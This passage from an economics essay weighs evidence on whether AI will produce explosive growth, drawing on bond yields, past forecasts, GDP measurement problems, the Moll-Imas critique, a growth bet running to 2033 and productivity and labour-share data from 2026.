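A 10% chance adds only 0.3 percentage points, because the bond's price is an average over all the possible outcomes. Money paid in a future where everyone is rich adds little to that average, but the other 90% of outcomes keep their full value. Even if growth made the bond's payment completely worthless in the good outcome, or extinction did so in the bad one, a probability p could raise the yield on a bond that pays out after T years by at most

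−ln(1 − p) / T.

For a 30-year bond and the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress, this comes to 0.5 points a year. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can move yields that much within months, so we can't tell from real yields whether investors agree with the average economist or give no thought to AI. Real yields are still evidence against the view that most investors share the AI Futures Project's expectations and think explosive growth will follow.

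Looking at yields on particular days avoids some background noise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard relationship, this means investors expected less growth than before, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity were less likely.

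The result is surprising if new models were good news for growth. Investors may have expected even better models. But there were few major releases in the two years studied, and other economic news came out in the weeks after each one, so any explanation of the fall is less certain than the fall itself. The study also ends before the advances of 2025 and 2026, which changed many forecasters' minds.

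Yields may also fall because people fear losing income. The simple formula treats the economy as one person who receives all the gains, but workers may expect lower wages even if AI raises average income. They would then have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. People also save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. An investor could therefore expect an enormous increase in GDP without expecting high interest rates, at least until companies borrow heavily to build machines.

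Investors who expect fast growth could correct a mistaken market if they had enough money and patience. If the real yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rose from 2.5% to 5%, its price would fall by about half, and anyone who had bet against the bond would make a large profit. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that such opportunities make it hard to believe the market is badly wrong. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds before the trader runs out of money. It is also least attractive to people with the most extreme expectations, because they expect any winnings to arrive when everyone is already rich or no one is alive to spend them.

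Share prices are an even less reliable guide. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. With a curvature of 1, the two effects cancel out for a company whose profits grow at the same rate as the economy, so its shares are worth the same multiple of current profits at 10% growth as at 2%. With a higher curvature, faster growth lowers that multiple. Investors may therefore bid up AI companies' shares because they expect those companies to take a larger portion of profits, even if they don't expect the whole economy to grow faster.

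## Checking a forecast against data and past errors

Many older predictions about machines and growth can already be compared with what happened, and new economic data can show within a few years whether a forecast of very fast growth is proving accurate. Nobody can yet score a forecast for the late 2040s, whether it comes from a model, a survey or the bond market.

### How earlier predictions turned out

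The best-known failed forecast is Herbert Simon's claim in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), quoted in *This week in The History of AI*, that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts a 1957 lecture in which Simon and Allen Newell announced that machines could think, learn and create. They expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

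Fewer people have put a number on long-run growth and waited long enough to be checked. The table compares four who did.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| John Maynard Keynes, 1930 | Income in rich countries four to eight times higher within a century | US income per person is already more than six times higher |
| Herbert Simon, mid-1960s | Average US family income of $28,000 after 2000, in 1966 dollars | About $12,000 in 2000 |
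| Ray Kurzweil, about 2001 | US growth of at least 3.5% a year | A little over 2% a year from 2002 to 2024 |
| Jeremy Grantham, 2012 | US growth of about 0.9% a year to 2030 | Over 2% a year so far |

Keynes's forecast was the most accurate, and its range implies growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) notes that Keynes also worried that machines would destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared. Simon's figure, from the same article, assumed growth of 3% a year. The economist Robert Heilbroner scoffed at it because he thought people would eventually have all they wanted. Simon's forecast was too high because incomes grew more slowly than he assumed, not because people ran out of things to want.

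Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to keep accelerating, avoided exact economic forecasts. The Foundation for American Innovation inferred the 3.5% figure from his claim that the economy could safely grow faster than the Federal Reserve thought. Grantham, an investor, was too cautious. TheBlaze's *Noted investor U.S. on the road to zero growth* (2012) reports that he considered the old growth rate "gone forever". The US economy would have to shrink by more than a tenth by 2030 for his forecast to come true.

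In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the most famous estimate of jobs at risk, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. US employers added about 20 million jobs in the ten years after the paper appeared.

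That doesn't strictly refute the estimate, since Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, not how many jobs would go. But many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. Such estimates also depend heavily on the method. In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at individual workers' tasks rather than whole occupations, and put only 9% of US jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also held up poorly. They gave lorry drivers a 79% chance of automation and writers 4%, yet AI learned to write competently before it learned to drive most lorries. Estimates of this kind remain popular. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), an Oxford author reports that his research group considers up to 50% of British and US jobs vulnerable.

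Forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI's score on a test of competition mathematics. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that score in July 2025. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in 2023 that AI would not get top marks in his exams by 2029, and admits in *Explosive Growth Bet* that he will probably lose. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of having doubted further progress at every stage since 2019, though this is an opponent's account.

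### What so few cases can establish

These records suggest that people expect machines to change the economy sooner than they do, and expect AI to pass tests later than it does. The same person could make both mistakes, so forecasters who have just seen AI beat their expectations should be careful about raising their growth forecasts by the same amount.

But this evidence is weak. If five forecasts of faster growth each had a 30% chance of being right, all five would still be wrong 17% of the time, assuming they were independent. Actual forecasts aren't independent, because people writing in the same decade are influenced by the mood of the time. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that there were good reasons in the late 1960s to expect faster growth, just before growth slumped. Failures may also be overcounted, because people remember spectacular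 failures more easily than dull successes.

Simon was wrong about 1980 because machines then could do very little. His error is therefore evidence about forecasts of AI's abilities, but hardly any evidence about how an economy would respond to machines that could do all work.

Recent forecasts will provide a better test if they are specific enough. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) records many that people can check later. But Goldman Sachs's projection of 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year applies only once adoption is widespread. If the gain doesn't appear, Goldman can reply that adoption isn't widespread yet.

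### Why GDP may miss what AI does

Even an accurate forecast of AI's benefits could look wrong when checked against GDP. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 and prepares its tax return with a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300, although the family still gets its return. GDP also leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home, so an AI tutor that helps parents teach their children adds little to GDP beyond its subscription price. If that price stays at $20 a month while the tutor gets much better, measured output rises only if statisticians estimate the improvement and treat it as a price cut. They have long done this for computers, but it is harder for advice or teaching.

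Trammell argues that statisticians could in principle fix the omission of free services and housework by estimating their value. New products are a deeper problem, because real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each product's quantity, weighted by spending, and a product that didn't exist last year has no growth rate. If people keep switching to new products, the rapid growth of the old ones gets less and less weight. A guest on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* says bluntly that real GDP "is not a quantity". *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) concludes that theory alone can't tell us whether full automation would raise measured growth.

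Falling prices have a similar effect. Suppose AI services are 10% of an economy, and their productivity rises 100-fold over ten years while nothing else improves. Suppose also that σ is 0.5 and workers move freely to wherever they are needed.

| | Start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Output of AI services | 10 | 110 |
| Output of everything else | 90 | 99 |
| Price of AI services relative to everything else | 1 | 0.01 |
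| AI services' share of spending | 10% | 1.1% |
| Real GDP | 100 | 121 |

When something's price falls to a hundredth of what it was, people buy 11 times as much, so they spend far less on it. Measured at the original prices, total output would more than double, to 209. US statisticians update the prices continually, so their measure of output rises only to 121. Growth on that measure falls from 4.2% in the first year to 0.6% in the tenth, even though AI services improve at the same pace throughout.

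The 121 reflects a real effect rather than a measurement error, because people get less benefit from each extra unit of something they already have plenty of. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, points out that agriculture and manufacturing have lost share in the same way. The same effect may also help explain a puzzle that the newsletter Import AI describes. One paper finds that the US "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year, yet its growth is hard to see in total GDP. Growth of 2,000% means 21 times as much output, but if the price of each unit falls by 95% over the same year, spending rises by only 5%.

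The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP figures can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include huge spending on data centres, and can understate its wider effect on productivity. Companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense rather than an investment, so GDP leaves out some of what they create.

### Testing a forecast of 10% to 15% growth

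Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could raise economic growth to about 10% to 15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Ben Moll is an economist, and Alex Imas directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, though the post gives their personal views. They accept that AI's abilities are growing very rapidly and that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they question five assumptions that they say must all hold for that to happen.

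They recommend first converting growth rates into the size of the economy. At 10% a year, the economy would be 4.2 times its present size after 15 years, and at 15% it would be 8.1 times. Growth is unlikely to jump at once. If it stays at 2% for the first five years, it has to average 14% over the next ten for the economy to reach 4.2 times its present size.

Even some enthusiasts doubt that automation will be fast and cover the whole economy. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* reports that Andreessen, a venture capitalist, expects government restrictions to slow adoption in health care, education and housing. The best reply is that fast growth may not require automating the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive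 growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks, but its model sets σ at 1, which rules out bottlenecks.

By a more cautious estimate from the simplified version of GATE's formula, adding 8 percentage points to annual growth would require machines to take over an extra 3% of the remaining human tasks every year if σ is 0.6, or 5% if σ is 0.3. Added to the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past, this is roughly three to four times the historical rate. The estimate also assumes that displaced workers find other work immediately and that firms can build enough equipment. The reply therefore weakens the claim that automation must cover the whole economy, but automation would still have to be much faster than before.

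**People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** Spending could shift instead to personal care, jobs too messy to automate or scarce physical inputs. The Korea Times column makes a simple version of this argument. If AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which are about 20% of the US economy, total output would rise by only 20%, or 1.8% a year over ten years. But the column assumes that AI will do little for construction and elderly care, so it is partly a forecast that robots will fail at such work.

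A stronger reply is that output could rise eightfold even if people insisted on human labour for a quarter of what they consume, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate. Growth of 10% a year for 15 years would raise output only about fourfold, while growth of 15% would reach the eightfold limit. A preference for human work is therefore a better argument against the top of Amodei's range than against the bottom. As for physical inputs, Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that factories could reproduce themselves very quickly if labour were free.

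**Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Workers who lose their income will buy less, but Imas finds in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that this fall in demand would shrink the economy only under assumptions that are probably too extreme. He still thinks lost wages could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts, and suggests giving people a stake in a public investment fund. On Patel's podcast, Imas and Trammell also discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely.

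Investment is the harder part of this assumption. A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde produces annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). The same technology can therefore raise growth enough to meet Amodei's forecast or leave it almost unchanged.

**AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much value.** A steady level of damage would lower output without lowering its growth rate. To cut growth from 10% to 5%, attacks would have to destroy an additional 4.5% of the economy's output every year. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix security flaws. The larger danger is probably that one severe attack would make firms and governments afraid to let AI control important systems. That would slow automation, so it is mainly a reason to doubt the first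 assumption.

**AI automates research and technology advances explosively.** Growth of 10% to 15% may not require this. The fully automated economy in the earlier example invests 40% of its output and grows 15% a year with no new technology. So Moll and Imas's five conditions are not all strictly necessary, because very heavy investment can replace faster technological progress. But machines must do every job in that example, which makes the first assumption harder to meet.

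Amodei's range thus depends most on the speed of automation and on investment. Growth of 10% by the early 2040s is possible, but it would require both to break with historical experience within 15 years, which is a lot to expect.

Moll and Imas consider growth of 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline than double-digit growth, though they stress the enormous uncertainty and say they aren't making a forecast. They still call such growth massive, and it exceeds the 3.5% that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected for the late 2040s if AI progressed rapidly.

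### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll has also put money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that five people agreed in August. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000.

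The terms rule out several accidental ways to win. Each quarter's figure has to be 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics start counting AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the result depends on the government's third estimate for that quarter.

That last rule could matter. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to 2030. If the population grows by 0.5%, GDP per person grows by about 14.8%, and Moll still wins unless growth rises further.

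At odds of 4 to 1, both sides would break even if the chance of fast growth were 20%, so the bet shows that MacAskill thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower. Money also matters less to people who are about to become much richer, although MacAskill would give his winnings to charity. Moll wins whether growth is 2% or 12%, so the bet can't distinguish between the two, and a loss for MacAskill would rule out very few possibilities for the 2040s.

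Barnett and Ted Sanders have a longer bet on whether world output or energy use will exceed its previous peak by 30% in a single year before 2043. A series of bets at 4%, 7% and 10% growth would provide more information sooner.

### Signs that growth is speeding up

Trammell and Korinek identify steady growth and a fairly steady labour share as two long-standing regularities that AI might break. Both are worth watching, along with investment, robots and interest rates. The thresholds below are judgements, each far enough outside ordinary experience that normal fluctuations would seldom reach it for long.

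| Indicator | Rough sign of a fast path | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| US labour productivity | Grows by more than 4% a year over two years | Up 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| US labour share | Falls by more than 2 percentage points a year for two years | 53.0%, down 1.1 points in two quarters |
| US private investment | Exceeds 25% of GDP | Roughly 18% in 2025 |
| Humanoid robots | Production at least doubles every year, and most robots do paid physical work | Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, but only 18% went to factories and logistics |
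| 30-year real interest rate | Stays above 4% without a surge in government borrowing | About 2.5% for most of 2025, with yields rising in 2026 |

The investment threshold is well above the usual post-war maximum of about 20% of GDP, but well below what explosive growth requires in most of the models. The interest-rate threshold is close to what a 50% chance of 10% growth would produce in the earlier bond example. None of these signs would be enough alone. A recession can raise productivity if firms lay off their least productive workers, and a rise in profits can lower the labour share without any automation.

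Employment and productivity data together also help to distinguish theories. As AI Frontiers explains, Acemoglu expects workers to move from jobs like call-centre work into health care, education and skilled trades, where AI helps less. In that case, employment would shift a lot while total productivity barely changed. On a fast path, productivity would also rise in the jobs they moved into.

### Reading the 2026 figures

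US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the latest quarter, the third of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7%, while hours worked barely rose. Over the whole year, productivity rose by only 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

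An annual rate assumes that one quarter's growth continues for a year, so it multiplies any error in that quarter's figure by about four. Productivity rose by 0.9% in the quarter. If statisticians later find that they overestimated output by 0.4%, the annual rate drops by 1.6 percentage points.

Revisions of that size do happen:

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
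| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) published the first of these estimates. Quartz's *US worker productivity first quarter 2026 revised lower* (2026) reported that the cut to 0.3% was larger than economists expected.

The longer trend is somewhat better evidence. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. But if annual growth typically varies by 1.5 points around its average, chance would produce a gap of about 0.7 points between two periods this short. Much of the period since 2019 also came before firms used generative AI. A jump to 5% growth would stand out within two or three years, whereas an extra half point from AI could take decades to confirm from overall productivity figures.

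The labour share comes closest to its threshold. It was already at a record low of 54.1% in the first quarter, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), and fell to 53.0% in the third. That is officially the lowest since 1947, although the first estimate for the second quarter was lower, at 52.8%, so the bureau must have revised it up since. The share fell 1.1 points in two quarters, and would pass the threshold if it kept falling at that rate for two years. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it falls by 15 points by 2030, or more than 4 points a year.

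Investment is harder to interpret because it raises GDP whether or not the data centres prove useful. The five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and may invest about twice as much in 2026. An increase of $380 billion would add at most 1.2% to a $31 trillion economy, and less after subtracting imported chips and spending abroad. If investment then stays at the higher level, its direct contribution to growth drops to zero. The spending shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, but that expectation can only be tested against later sales and productivity.

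The same problem affects Elon Musk's prediction, reported in The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*, that AI will roughly double US growth to 4% in 2027. The forecast has a date and a number, so it will be easy to check. But 4% growth from building data centres would be much weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration than the same growth from higher productivity in the firms that use them.

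Real interest rates have started to rise, as would be expected with fast growth. The same article cites a brokerage that attributes much of the recent rise in bond yields to real rates. It also lists heavy government borrowing, policy changes in Japan, and spending on infrastructure and defence as causes. The Federal Reserve is also raising rates, which the Cato Institute says it saw no chance of doing earlier in the year. A rise in yields would be stronger evidence of AI-driven growth if it continued after central banks stopped raising rates and governments borrowed less.
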